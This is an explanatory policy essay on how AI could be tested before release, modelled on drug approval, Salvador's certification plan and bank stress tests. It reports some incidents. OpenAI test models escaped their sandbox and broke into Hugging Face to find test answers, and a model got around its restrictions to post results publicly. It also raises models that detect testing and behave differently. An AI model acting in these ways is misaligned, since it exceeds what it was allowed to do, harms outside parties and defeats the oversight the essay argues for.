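In 1937 the American company S.E. Massengill began selling a liquid form of a common drug for strep throat. The company had checked the liquid's flavour, appearance and smell, but not its toxicity. It contained a poisonous chemical used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. The next year Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused birth defects, mostly outside the United States, Congress also required trials of effectiveness. Cole Salvador tells this history in *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes an approval system for AI.

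The burden of proof is on the drug's maker. A company can't sell a drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts the evidence for it, so the FDA can keep a drug off the market without showing that it is dangerous.

A drug's maker first studies it in laboratories and usually in animals. Phase 1 trials then give it to a few dozen people to find a safe dose. Phase 2 trials give it to up to several hundred patients to look for signs that it works and for common side effects. Phase 3 trials compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment, often in thousands of patients. The FDA has traditionally wanted at least two well-controlled trials, according to *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics*. Together the trials can take a decade, and the FDA's review usually takes another six to ten months. After approval, the maker must keep reporting side effects, and the FDA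 can require more studies, add warnings or seek the drug's withdrawal.

### How many people, and for how long

In the 1990s, regulators in Europe, Japan and the United States agreed on how many people should take a drug before it is approved for use lasting more than six months in conditions that aren't life-threatening. The table shows the numbers from the European Medicines Agency's guideline *ICH Topic E 1 Population Exposure* (1995), which is still in force.

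| People who take the drug | For how long | What this should reveal |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,500 in total | Any length of time | Side effects that about 1% of patients get within three months |
| 300 to 600 | Six months | Delayed side effects in roughly 0.5% to 5% of patients |
| 100 | One year | If nobody has a serious side effect, the yearly rate is probably no more than 3% |

The 3% in the last row also comes from the rule of three (3/100). For all 1,500 people, the rule gives a limit of 1 in 500. According to the guideline, trials before approval are not expected to characterise harms that affect fewer than 1 in 1,000 patients. If ten million people take a drug that seriously harms 1 in 2,000 of them, 5,000 people will suffer a harm that the trials could easily have missed.

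A more common harm can also escape notice if it looks like ordinary illness. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after its US approval, because a long trial found more heart attacks and strokes among people taking it than among those taking a placebo. Many older patients have heart attacks anyway, so a doctor could hardly tell which ones the drug had caused. It is similarly hard to tell whether a chatbot has caused a user's loneliness.

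Developers couldn't simply copy these numbers for AI. The trial by Kirk and colleagues had 2,028 participants, more than the guideline's total, but it lasted only four weeks. Small numbers are acceptable for the guideline's longer periods because experience suggests that most drug side effects first appear within a few months, but nobody has comparable experience with chatbots. The numbers also work best for harms that a doctor can recognise and count. Detecting a small average change, such as a slight rise in loneliness, takes a larger trial.

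The guideline's exceptions may be more useful for AI testing than its numbers. It calls for larger or longer studies when animal tests or related drugs suggest that harm may develop late. By the same reasoning, a new companion chatbot would need a longer trial than a coding tool, because researchers have reason to suspect that earlier companion chatbots have slow effects.

### What comes to light after approval

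In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017) followed the 222 new medicines that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Over a median follow-up of 11.7 years, 71 of them (32%) had at least one safety event. The first event came a median of 4.2 years after approval. The 123 events were 61 boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a US drug label), 59 safety communications and 3 withdrawals.

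The FDA wasn't necessarily wrong to approve this third of new drugs, since nearly all of them stayed on sale, with better information about their risks. Joseph Ross, one of the researchers, takes the safety communications as a sign that the FDA follows new drugs well, according to The Hospitalist. But the study shows that even a demanding approval process leaves slow and rare harms to later monitoring. That monitoring has to continue for a long time. An earlier study cited in *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* found that only half of new boxed warnings came within seven years of a drug's introduction.

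*Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* reports later safety actions for 36 (69%) of 52 cancer drugs that received accelerated approval, a faster route based on early evidence. Most of these actions were ordinary additions to the label's warnings, which Downing and colleagues did not count. By their narrower definition, at most 12 of the 52 drugs had an event, so comparing the 69% with their much lower percentage can't show that faster approval caused more harm.

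Collecting reports after approval is not enough either. *Analysis of Mandatory Post‐Marketing Surveillance Studies Supports Revised Regulatory Requirements in Korea* examined 24 studies that South Korea had required drug makers to conduct. None had a comparison group, so they could not show whether patients who took a drug had more health problems than similar patients who didn't. An AI developer that only counted complaints would have the same problem.

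### Salvador's plan for approving AI models

*Certified Safe* is the fullest plan for applying approval regulation to leading AI models. Salvador, who wrote it as a Harvard undergraduate, based it mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new aircraft designs, with some ideas from drug approval. It proposes a new federal agency to oversee every model that a developer planned to train with more than 10^26 operations. The developer would need the agency's agreement to move from one phase to the next.

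| Phase | What the developer provides | What the agency decides |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | The amount of computation it intends to use | Whether the model needs certification |
| Before training | The design, a timetable, safety and security measures, and predictions of the model's abilities at several points in training | Whether training may begin |
| Training | Test results at those points and a plan for the final tests | What the model must satisfy before release, and whether the test plan is adequate |
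| Final tests | Results and arguments for each requirement | Whether to allow release, and for which uses |
| After release | Incident reports and repeated capability tests | Whether to inspect, fine, or suspend or revoke approval |

The developer's predictions of its model's capabilities are an unusual feature. If the model turned out much more capable than predicted, the agency could demand stronger security or pause training. This would give developers a reason to understand a model before building it.

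The final decision would depend on the list of requirements. Aircraft rules are specific. For example, emergency lights must work for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. Salvador wants AI requirements to be similarly testable, for example by setting a maximum rate of harmful answers on a bias benchmark. For vaguer requirements, the developer would combine several kinds of evidence into a structured argument called a safety case. The agency would have full access to the model and repeat some of the developer's experiments, which it would choose in secret.

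Salvador is frank about the difficulties. He grades twelve of them and calls five "deep", meaning that approval can't succeed without much more work on them:

- A company could secretly use an uncertified model, especially among its own staff.
- Nobody knows how to write a complete list of requirements, because some dangers are still unknown.
- Existing tests may not be able to show that a model meets each requirement.
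- A fixed computing threshold goes out of date. Salvador cites an estimate that the cost of training a model with the abilities expected at 10^26 operations would fall from over $150 million in 2024 to $1 million by 2028.
- Reviews could delay American developers too much.

He wants governments and researchers to start work immediately on better tests, a list of conditions for release, and ways to detect large training runs. He also wants protection for whistleblowers and for developers' secrets in place before approval begins. He thinks all the difficulties can be overcome. The second and third look the hardest, since an agency can't work out what to test for just by adding money and inspectors.

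Companies can also cheat on regulatory tests. Volkswagen fitted 11 million vehicles with devices that reduced emissions during laboratory tests but not in normal driving. An AI model that detects when it is being tested and behaves differently could mislead a regulator in much the same way, even if its developer never intended it to.

The plan has a more basic gap in how it handles slow harms. Its requirements would cover societal harms such as bias and misinformation, but the evidence would come mostly from benchmarks, red-teaming and other tests of the model. Salvador borrows medicine's approval gate but not its long trials on people. After release, incident reports and repeated capability tests would do little to reveal whether people were gradually losing skills.

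### Proposals since Certified Safe

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a more gradual route. At first, developers would only notify the government of very large training runs and share their test results. Later they would also submit risk assessments, and regulators might eventually approve both the training and the release. Companies that refused to take part could lose access to the advanced chips they need.

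Belfield's route would let officials learn from several rounds of tests before they had to make binding decisions. But it relies on only five to ten companies being able to train leading models, and he acknowledges that better algorithms could change this. By 2026 the idea of an approval gate had reached Congress in Schiff's bill.

AI developers' release schedules have changed more than the proposals have. Salvador assumed that a company would release a new generation of models every one or two years, but in 2026 Anthropic released three versions of Mythos in five months. Even after decades of improvement, the FDA's median review of a new drug took 11 months in 2022. An AI regulator would have to review each version many times faster than that or approve some changes without a full review.

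### How far AI resembles a drug

The tablets a patient buys have the same active ingredient and dose as those in the trial, but chatbots change every few months, sometimes in ways their developers don't foresee, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o. Salvador would let a developer adjust a released model to fix safety problems, as long as it told the agency and, for significant changes, repeated a sample of the tests. Since 2022, US law has let the FDA approve plans for medical devices that contain software, which set out in advance what changes the maker may make and how it will test them. Such plans might work for routine chatbot updates, but a developer can't describe a new model's abilities in advance if it discovers them only after training.

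A drug's intended use is also much narrower than a general-purpose model's. The FDA approves a drug for particular conditions. Doctors can prescribe it for others, but a trained person still usually decides who gets it. A boxed warning works largely because doctors read it. A general-purpose model may help with a tax return, a break-up and a hospital rota, usually with no professional between it and the user. Approving a particular product, such as a tutoring app for teenagers, would be easier than approving the model it runs on.

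Drug trials can measure survival or blood pressure, but people disagree about what a chatbot should do for its users. Medicine has a milder version of this problem when trials measure a substitute, such as whether a tumour shrinks, because waiting to see who survives would take years. The international guideline suggests that regulators may need more safety data when the evidence of benefit relies on a substitute. OpenAI's thumbs-up ratings were a similar substitute, and a regulator could reasonably have asked for more evidence about users' wellbeing.

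The comparison is weakest for systemic risks. A drug trial normally assumes that one patient's result doesn't depend on how many other people take the drug. Antibiotics break this assumption, because bacteria become resistant as more people use them. A trial can show that an antibiotic cures an infection, but not how much resistance ten years of use will produce. Health authorities therefore monitor resistance and try to limit prescriptions. AI's effects on the labour market are more like antibiotic resistance than a side effect, because they depend on how widely AI is used.

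### How a bank stress test works

Bank supervisors deal with a similar problem. In a crisis, one bank can sensibly protect itself by selling bonds, but if every bank does so, prices fall and they all lose money.

In a stress test, the supervisor writes one scenario for all the banks, with figures for unemployment, house prices, interest rates and so on. *Bank of England reveals Armageddon-style scenario for stress test* (Lyon, 2026) describes a scenario from June 2026 in which world trade breaks down, inflation soars and the British economy shrinks. The supervisor and the banks then use the scenario to estimate each bank's losses and earnings over the next few years.

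The result of a bank stress test is usually a capital ratio. Capital is the money that can absorb a bank's losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything, and the ratio compares it with the bank's loans and investments, weighted by risk. Suppose a bank starts with a ratio of 12%, and in the scenario it loses 9 percentage points and earns back 4. It ends at 7%, above a minimum of, say, 4.5%. With the same losses and earnings, a bank that started at 8% would end at 3% and have to raise capital or take fewer risks.

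A shared scenario lets the supervisor compare banks and add up their losses, but the total alone doesn't show whether the system would survive. The Bank of England therefore also runs system-wide exercises, in which banks and other financial firms describe how they would respond to the same shock. In the first exercise, which ended in 2024, some firms planned to borrow from banks that turned out to be unwilling to lend. Each plan looked reasonable on its own, and the conflict appeared only when the Bank combined them. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) describes a second exercise, on private markets.

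### A success in 2009 and a blind spot in 2022

In early 2009, investors did not know which American banks could survive the financial crisis. The Federal Reserve and other supervisors tested the 19 largest against a deeper recession, with unemployment above 10% and a further steep fall in house prices. They estimated that the banks could lose about $600 billion over two years. In May they published results for each bank and told ten of them to raise about $75 billion in total. Most of these banks raised the money from private investors within months.

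Publishing the bank stress test results helped restore confidence because investors could see the assumptions and the estimated losses. But the government had also promised to provide capital to any bank that couldn't find it elsewhere. Without that promise, news of a shortfall might have started a panic. An AI stress test would also need a remedy ready for any firm that did badly.

The Federal Reserve's main scenario in 2022 was another severe recession, with unemployment at 10% and short-term interest rates close to zero. Every bank in the test stayed above its minimum capital. Interest rates then rose at the fastest pace in decades, which reduced the value of long-term bonds. Silicon Valley Bank held many of them. On March 9, 2023, its customers withdrew $42 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day. Signature Bank and First Republic failed within two months.

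Silicon Valley Bank hadn't taken part in the 2022 test because the rules gave banks that had recently grown to its size more time. It might well have passed, however careful the calculations, because the scenario left out the relevant danger by assuming low interest rates, which support bond prices. The test also measured capital, not whether customers might withdraw their money within hours.

Supervisors can reduce this problem by using several very different scenarios. They can also ask a bank to assume it has failed and work backwards to what could have caused the failure, a method called reverse stress testing. Neither method guarantees that anyone will think of the right danger.

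### A stress test for AI

Suppose 40 banks and insurers use agents built on the same model to check payments. In the supervisor's scenario, an update makes the model unreliable for three days. Each firm reports how soon it would notice, which work would stop and what it would use instead. All 40 plan to switch to the same rival model, and each would need five units of computing capacity. If the rival has 100 units to spare, any one firm could switch easily, but all 40 would need 200. Half the work would not get done, and only someone who sees all 40 plans could discover this.

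Some firms might plan to go back to checking payments by hand. A written plan would not show whether the staff still have the skill, so the supervisor could ask these firms to do it for a day.

An exercise like this can be run without predicting how likely the model is to fail, and it can treat a slow effect as an assumption. For example, a supervisor can ask how many mortgages would go unpaid if AI eliminated a fifth of office jobs, without knowing whether it will. In March 2026 the Bank of England was planning to examine a shock of roughly this kind and considering whether to include it in its bank stress tests, according to Bloomberg's *Bank of England to Scenario Plan an AI Shock* (2026).

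In January, Parliament's Treasury Committee said that regulators must test for AI-driven shocks (Gerace, 2026, *BOE, FCA must stress-test AI risks to financial system, lawmakers say*). The Bank's deputy governor rejected the committee's charge that the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach (Breeden, 2026, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*). She wrote that the Bank was developing scenarios for AI's economic effects and adding AI to its cyber and operational tests. She added that it was working with foreign partners on simulations of when trading agents might buy or sell together and worsen a crisis.

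Breeden judged that financial firms were not yet using advanced AI in a way that threatened the whole system, but that this could change quickly. The simulations therefore examine widespread use before it happens, which makes them close to a pre-release test for a systemic risk, but they share the weaknesses of other simulated markets.

In June, Breeden of the Bank of England said that trading agents might require new rules (Constantin, 2026, *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*). By November the Bank had decided to include threats from advanced AI in its 2027 operational resilience test, which will cover sophisticated cyber incidents and the disruption they cause (Business Quarter, 2026, *Bank plans frontier AI stress test*). The test is worthwhile, but it deals with sudden failures, not a gradual loss of skill or jobs.

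A financial supervisor can tell a bank to depend less on one model, but it normally has no power over the model's developer. British law lets the Treasury designate a supplier as a "critical third party", which puts its services to financial firms under regulators' oversight. The Treasury Committee wanted the major AI and cloud companies designated by the end of 2026. When Breeden replied in April, the Treasury had not designated any suppliers.

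Stress tests would be harder to run outside finance. Banks must give supervisors detailed records, and the capital ratio is a common measure of whether a bank would survive. Hospitals have no such measure for an AI failure. A health ministry could choose one, such as the number of patients a hospital would have to turn away in a week, but it would first have to find out which hospitals depend on which models.

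## What a testing regime would need to cover

The harms from an AI system become measurable at different times. Testers can check during training whether a model would help with weapons, but job losses appear only after employers have adopted it. The table shows what evidence a regulator could realistically get on five kinds of harm.

| Harm | Earliest evidence | Suitable method | Who must supply data | Result that should trigger action |
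|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe misuse | During training | Capability tests without safeguards, then attacks on the safeguards | Developer; outside evaluators | The model crosses a preset threshold and its safeguards fail |
| Rare failure | Final tests and staff use | Replayed conversations, forecasts, monitoring | Developer | Forecast failures at the planned scale exceed a preset limit |
| Slow effect on users | A trial before release for effects that take weeks; otherwise months or years after release | Randomised trial, then long follow-up | Developer; consenting users | The trial can't rule out harm above a preset size |
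| Joint failure of many systems | Simulations before release; firmer evidence once many firms use the model | Simulated markets, shared stress tests | Firms that use the model; their suppliers | Firms' backup plans conflict, or essential work stops |
| Society-wide change | Months or years after adoption | Repeated studies of whole sectors | Employers, statistical agencies, all large developers | An agreed indicator, such as young people's employment, falls by a set amount |

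The regulator should set the triggers in the last column before anyone sees the results. Otherwise a developer may find reasons to discount a bad result, as Anthropic did with its test of covert influence campaigns. Triggers set in advance will sometimes block a harmless product, though, so developers need a way to appeal.

### Testing before staff use

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The internal test measured their ability to carry out cyberattacks, and OpenAI had weakened their refusals to measure that ability in full. According to OpenAI (2026), the models got out of their isolated test environment, worked out that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that they took tens of thousands of actions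 over a weekend. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* adds that nobody had told them to target Hugging Face.

The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. A law requiring tests before public release would never have applied to that prototype.

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* warned in January 2025 that a powerful AI model can harm the public while it is still inside the company. Someone could steal it, an employee could misuse it, or it could pursue goals that nobody intended. Testing just before release can come too late to prevent these harms, though it makes sense for toys and cars, which mainly endanger the people who buy them. METR recommended forecasting dangerous capabilities before training and testing for them before widespread internal use at the latest. It also called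 for strong security early on, because a model's weights can be stolen for as long as they exist, even if the developer stops using the model.

The Hugging Face intrusion also shows that a test can itself be dangerous. Measuring a model's full ability often means switching off its safeguards. A law that required more such tests would need to set standards for containing them, including those that governments and outside evaluators run.

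Reporting rules also need to cover incidents that occur during tests. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced two days after OpenAI's disclosure, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a developer to slow, suspend or shut down its most powerful models. Its sponsors cited the intrusion, but the bill would probably not have required OpenAI to report it. Developers would have to report only incidents that occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. The draft is dated three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, so the sponsors may not have foreseen such a case.

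Starting with limited use by staff can reveal faults that formal tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for long periods. OpenAI told the model to post some results only on the company's internal messaging system, but the model got around its restrictions and posted them on a public site. OpenAI soon closed the post, but outsiders had already used the idea in their own work. After this and other incidents, OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It also began monitoring whole sequences of actions, since each step could look harmless alone, and then restored limited access.

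OpenAI published this largely reassuring account on July 20, the day before it disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion. It had deliberately left the new safeguards off during the cyber test.

OpenAI has since moved its checks earlier. In August it paused some training for two weeks to strengthen its research environments and monitoring, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. By November it had separate safeguards for research, staff use and release, and required a review before a model moved to the next stage, as OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes.

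OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any large reinforcement learning run on a leading model. Ideally these would be safety cases, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that safety cases are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

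In a safety case for staff use, a developer might claim that the model will not harm anyone outside the company. It could support this with evidence for three further claims: the model can't leave its test environment, monitoring will quickly detect it if it does, and someone can then shut it down. Before the July test, OpenAI could honestly have claimed that its environment was isolated, because nobody knew about the flaw the models later used. To make the safety case useful, the developer would therefore assume that the first claim is false and check whether the other two are enough.

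OpenAI sets these policies itself. Its *Preparedness Framework* from April 2025 requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches the "Critical" level, whether or not the company plans to release it, but OpenAI's leadership can reject its safety advisers' recommendations. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its duties under California and EU law, applies mostly to models it has released. It applies to internal use only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model circumvents oversight.

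A law could require developers to file a safety case before their staff use a model widely, and require an authority's approval only for models with the most dangerous capabilities. Requiring approval for every experiment would greatly slow research, including safety research, and few regulators would have enough staff to review every request.

### Which systems to cover

A rule can cover systems based on their training computation, capabilities, number of users or purpose. Developers know the planned computation before training starts, so it is the most practical trigger for early security checks and forecasts. But it becomes less reliable as training gets more efficient, and it misses small models that people grow attached to.

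Capability is a better trigger for safeguards against weapons and cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that the company needed further evidence and tests before concluding that Astra had reached the Critical level. A rule based only on capability therefore starts too late, unless developers must also report their forecasts and test during training.

The number of users matters more for slow effects and joint failures. China's rules on AI companions require a new assessment at 100,000 monthly users, and the EU's strictest platform rules start at 45 million. Purpose matters too, because an AI companion for lonely teenagers should go through a trial well before it has 100,000 users.

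Using all four would be sensible, with each triggering different duties. A small companion app would need a study of its users but no test for biological weapons. A secret research model would have no users to study, but it would need containment and capability tests. This is more complicated than a single threshold, but it would spare many companies irrelevant tests.

### Evaluators' access and time

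Experts broadly support outside testing. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts to rate 27 measures against four EU systemic risks: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, weapons and other threats to public safety, and discrimination. Depending on the risk, 62% to 87% agreed that independent audits before release would be effective, and 70% to 86% agreed that risk assessments before release would be.

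The survey is good evidence that specialists consider audits worth having, but not that audits work. It asked participants to assume that the law required each measure and that a competent regulator oversaw it, which removes much of the practical difficulty. Only a quarter of the 303 people invited took part, and about 8% of participants worked in industry. Some participants warned that audits alone may not deal with long-term or systemic risks.

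Testing depends heavily on what evaluators are allowed to see. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". In November the company named four organisations for a pilot: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the access is much narrower than promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

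OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Evaluators can ask to speak to other employees. A company has good reasons to protect its secrets and its staff's privacy. But an employee who wants to report a hidden problem is unlikely to do so through the company, so evaluators need at least one confidential channel that the company doesn't control.

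OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists the assessors' subjects as alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Someone studying slow effects would need different access, mainly to usage records and to users willing to answer questions, because even full access to OpenAI's internal messages would not show, for example, whether users see their friends less.

Evaluators also need to keep their tests secret, because a developer that knows the exact tests can train its model to pass them. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues recommend working towards systems in which evaluators can't copy the model's weights and developers can't see which tests the evaluators run. They think such systems are possible, but engineers still have to build them and work out how much access each test needs.

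Under Executive Order 14409, the head of the NSA both sets the secret cyber threshold and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors. These centres have secure facilities and don't depend on AI developers for money. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision. The paper also proposes that NIST publish criteria for the "trusted partners" that get early access to models.

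Both changes would make favouritism and mistakes easier to spot. But the centres depend on the Defense Department for much of their work, so they are more independent of developers than of the government. The proposals are also about cyber risk, and studies of users would need assessors with other skills.

The time allowed for testing should depend on the question. A month-long trial with users, for example, takes two or three months once recruitment and analysis are included. Some work need not delay a release. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) sets out a plan to assess each company's risk of losing control of its AI at regular intervals, instead of assessing one model at a time. Evaluators could then learn how a company works before a new model arrives.

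### From staff to 100 million users

In a staged release, a developer starts with few users and adds more as evidence accumulates. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues recommend this kind of cautious rollout, as in clinical trials, for studying effects on mental health. Under a stopping rule, the developer decides in advance which result will halt the release.

Suppose a company plans to offer 100 million people an assistant that remembers past conversations and can act in their email accounts. The model has already passed tests for dangerous capabilities, and the company has filed a safety case for staff use. The limits in the table are only examples.

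| Stage | Evidence | Decision rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 staff for four weeks | 800,000 monitored conversations | Pause after any serious unauthorised action; resume only after a fix and a new test for the fault |
| 4,000 volunteers for four weeks | Randomised trial against the products people already use | Continue only if the trial rules out a rise in loneliness of 0.1 SD or more |
| 1 million users for ten weeks | Serious harms compared with those in 1 million similar people without the assistant | Pause if the assistant's users have 40 more cases |
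| 10 million users | Drills in which offices and hospitals lose the assistant for a day | Don't expand in a sector until its essential work can continue |
| 100 million users | Yearly follow-up of a large group; studies of whole sectors | Restrict the feature responsible if harm exceeds the preset limit |

If the staff stage produces no serious unauthorised action, the true rate could still be about 1 in 270,000 conversations, by the rule of three. With 100 million people each having five conversations a day, that rate would allow almost 1,900 such actions daily. The company would therefore also need forecasts and replayed conversations, and should limit what the assistant can do without confirmation.

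For the volunteer trial, the rule in the table requires the whole 95% confidence interval for the increase in loneliness to lie below 0.1 SD. A system whose true effect is below that limit is more likely to pass if the trial is larger. If the rule instead stopped a release only when the trial found a statistically significant harm, a company could pass by running a poor study. With 100 people in each group, a trial would miss a real increase of 0.1 SD about nine times in ten.

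If about 1,570 people remain in each group, the interval extends about 0.07 SD on either side of the estimate, so the assistant meets the 0.1 SD limit only if the estimated increase in loneliness is below about 0.03 SD. An assistant with no effect on loneliness would pass about 80% of the time, while one that increased it by 0.1 SD would pass only about 2.5% of the time. The company could recruit more people to reduce the risk that an assistant with no effect fails. The limit is low because even an effect of 0.1 SD matters across 100 million users.

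The stage with a million users can detect rarer harms. Suppose a certain kind of mental-health emergency normally affects 100 people in a million over ten weeks, and the assistant doubles that rate. The difference between the groups would reach 40 cases after about four weeks. If the company had given the assistant to all 100 million people at once, about 4,000 extra people would have suffered such an emergency in those four weeks.

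The company would check the numbers every week, and repeated checks make a false alarm more likely. If each of ten weekly checks has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 19%. The table therefore requires a difference of 40 cases, which a harmless assistant would reach by chance less than 1% of the time.

These calculations assume that the two groups are alike and that researchers learn about nearly every emergency. The company could ask people who request the assistant for consent to use their health records, and randomly choose which of them get it first. Some people in the comparison group would probably switch to a rival product, which would make any difference between the groups harder to detect.

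### Updates

The first three stages take 18 weeks, longer than the intervals between Anthropic's Mythos releases in 2026. No developer could repeat all three stages for every version and keep that pace. A regime would need to distinguish routine updates from those that could change the assistant's effects on people.

The EU's Code leaves much of this judgement to the developer. A measurable trigger would be safer. The developer could run the old and new versions on the same conversations and score both for flattery, warmth and unauthorised actions. If any score rose by more than a set amount, the developer would have to repeat the volunteer trial. New features, such as permanent memory, should also trigger a trial even if the model hasn't changed.

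The developer should compare each version with the last one that went through a full trial. Otherwise, it could make the assistant slightly warmer ten times in a row, with each change too small to require a full trial, and never have to study the large cumulative change.

### Data and powers after release

In the survey by Uuk and colleagues, reporting incidents and sharing security information had the strongest support of any measure, from 70% to 91% depending on the risk. Participants compared it to reporting in aviation and wanted it to include near misses. OpenAI began reporting voluntarily in September 2026 with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which came with six reports on its models' unexpected or concerning behaviour over the previous six months.

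Slow effects rarely produce an incident to report, so developers should also have to keep suitable usage records, let approved researchers contact consenting users, and help maintain a comparison group of people without the assistant. Researchers need to set up that group before full release, because comparable people will be hard to find once 100 million others have the assistant. Employers and public agencies would have to supply data on jobs.

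Regulators also need powers short of withdrawing a whole model, which is so disruptive that an authority may hesitate to do it even when the evidence is fairly strong. They could order a developer to switch off memory, limit use by minors, stop new registrations or return to an earlier version. OpenAI was able to reverse the GPT-4o update in about a day because it still had the previous version, and a rule could require every developer to keep one ready.

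Withdrawing a service suddenly can also hurt the people a regulator is trying to protect. When Chinese companies removed companion characters, many users looked for replacements, including on apps with poor safeguards. If the danger isn't immediate, a regulator could first close the service to new users and give existing ones time and help to leave.

### Models that cannot be recalled

None of these powers works well on open-weight models, since people can keep and modify their own copies and the developer receives no usage records from those copies. A stopping rule is useful only until the weights are public, so any evidence that could justify stopping has to come before then.

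Uuk and colleagues describe a staged release, in which the developer first offers the model through its own servers, where it can monitor use and withdraw access, and publishes the weights only later. The first stage could expose faults in the model's ordinary behaviour, but it would not show what people could do after removing the safeguards, so testers should also retrain the model to cause harm. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues recommend such tests. They also recommend filtering dangerous material out of the training data, which they describe as currently the hardest safeguard to remove after release.

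Strict rules for open models would hinder some research. Kirk and colleagues were able to adjust a chatbot's warmth with such precision because Llama's weights were public. For effects that develop slowly, it makes more sense to regulate the companies that build popular apps on open models, since they have the users and the records.

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues estimate that open models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the ability. Tests of closed models can therefore give early warning of what open models may soon be able to do. If a new closed model can find serious flaws in hospital software, hospitals may have only a few months to fix them before anyone can download a similar model. The regime should quickly share such results with the people who can act on them, even if the closed model is well protected.

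### False assurance

A serious objection to testing is that a pass can make people less careful. A hospital may skip its own checks because a regulator has approved the model, and a parent may assume that a "tested" chatbot is good for a child when the tests were about weapons. Developers may also work towards the tests and neglect what they don't cover. If the tests miss the main danger, publicly approving a model could leave people worse off than admitting that nobody knows whether it is safe.

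One reply is that testers can state what they have not tested. In a 2025 passage about OpenAI's GPT-4.5, reproduced on the Longterm Wiki, METR wrote that its tests were not enough to rule out all large-scale risks, partly because tests before release don't address internal use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) also describes the limits of each of the company's methods.

Such statements are useful to specialists, but few parents will read them, and a warning on page 150 of a system card won't do much to counter advertising that the product is safe. The limits of the evidence should therefore restrict what the company may do. A company that has tested its assistant only on adults for four weeks could sell it to adults but not market it to teenagers, and could state on the label that nobody has studied longer use. The company would then have a financial reason to study teenagers and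 longer use. The drawback is that some teenagers would have to wait for a product that would have helped them.

The objection is a weak reason to abandon testing, though it does justify avoiding a general certificate of safety. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues judge that many recent AI incidents were preventable with existing methods, so a regime would help even if it only made developers use those methods consistently. A list of untested dangers would also have been useful in April 2025, when OpenAI knew that sycophancy was a risk but had no release test for it. No such list can include a danger nobody has thought of, so developers should start with a few users and be able to stop the release.
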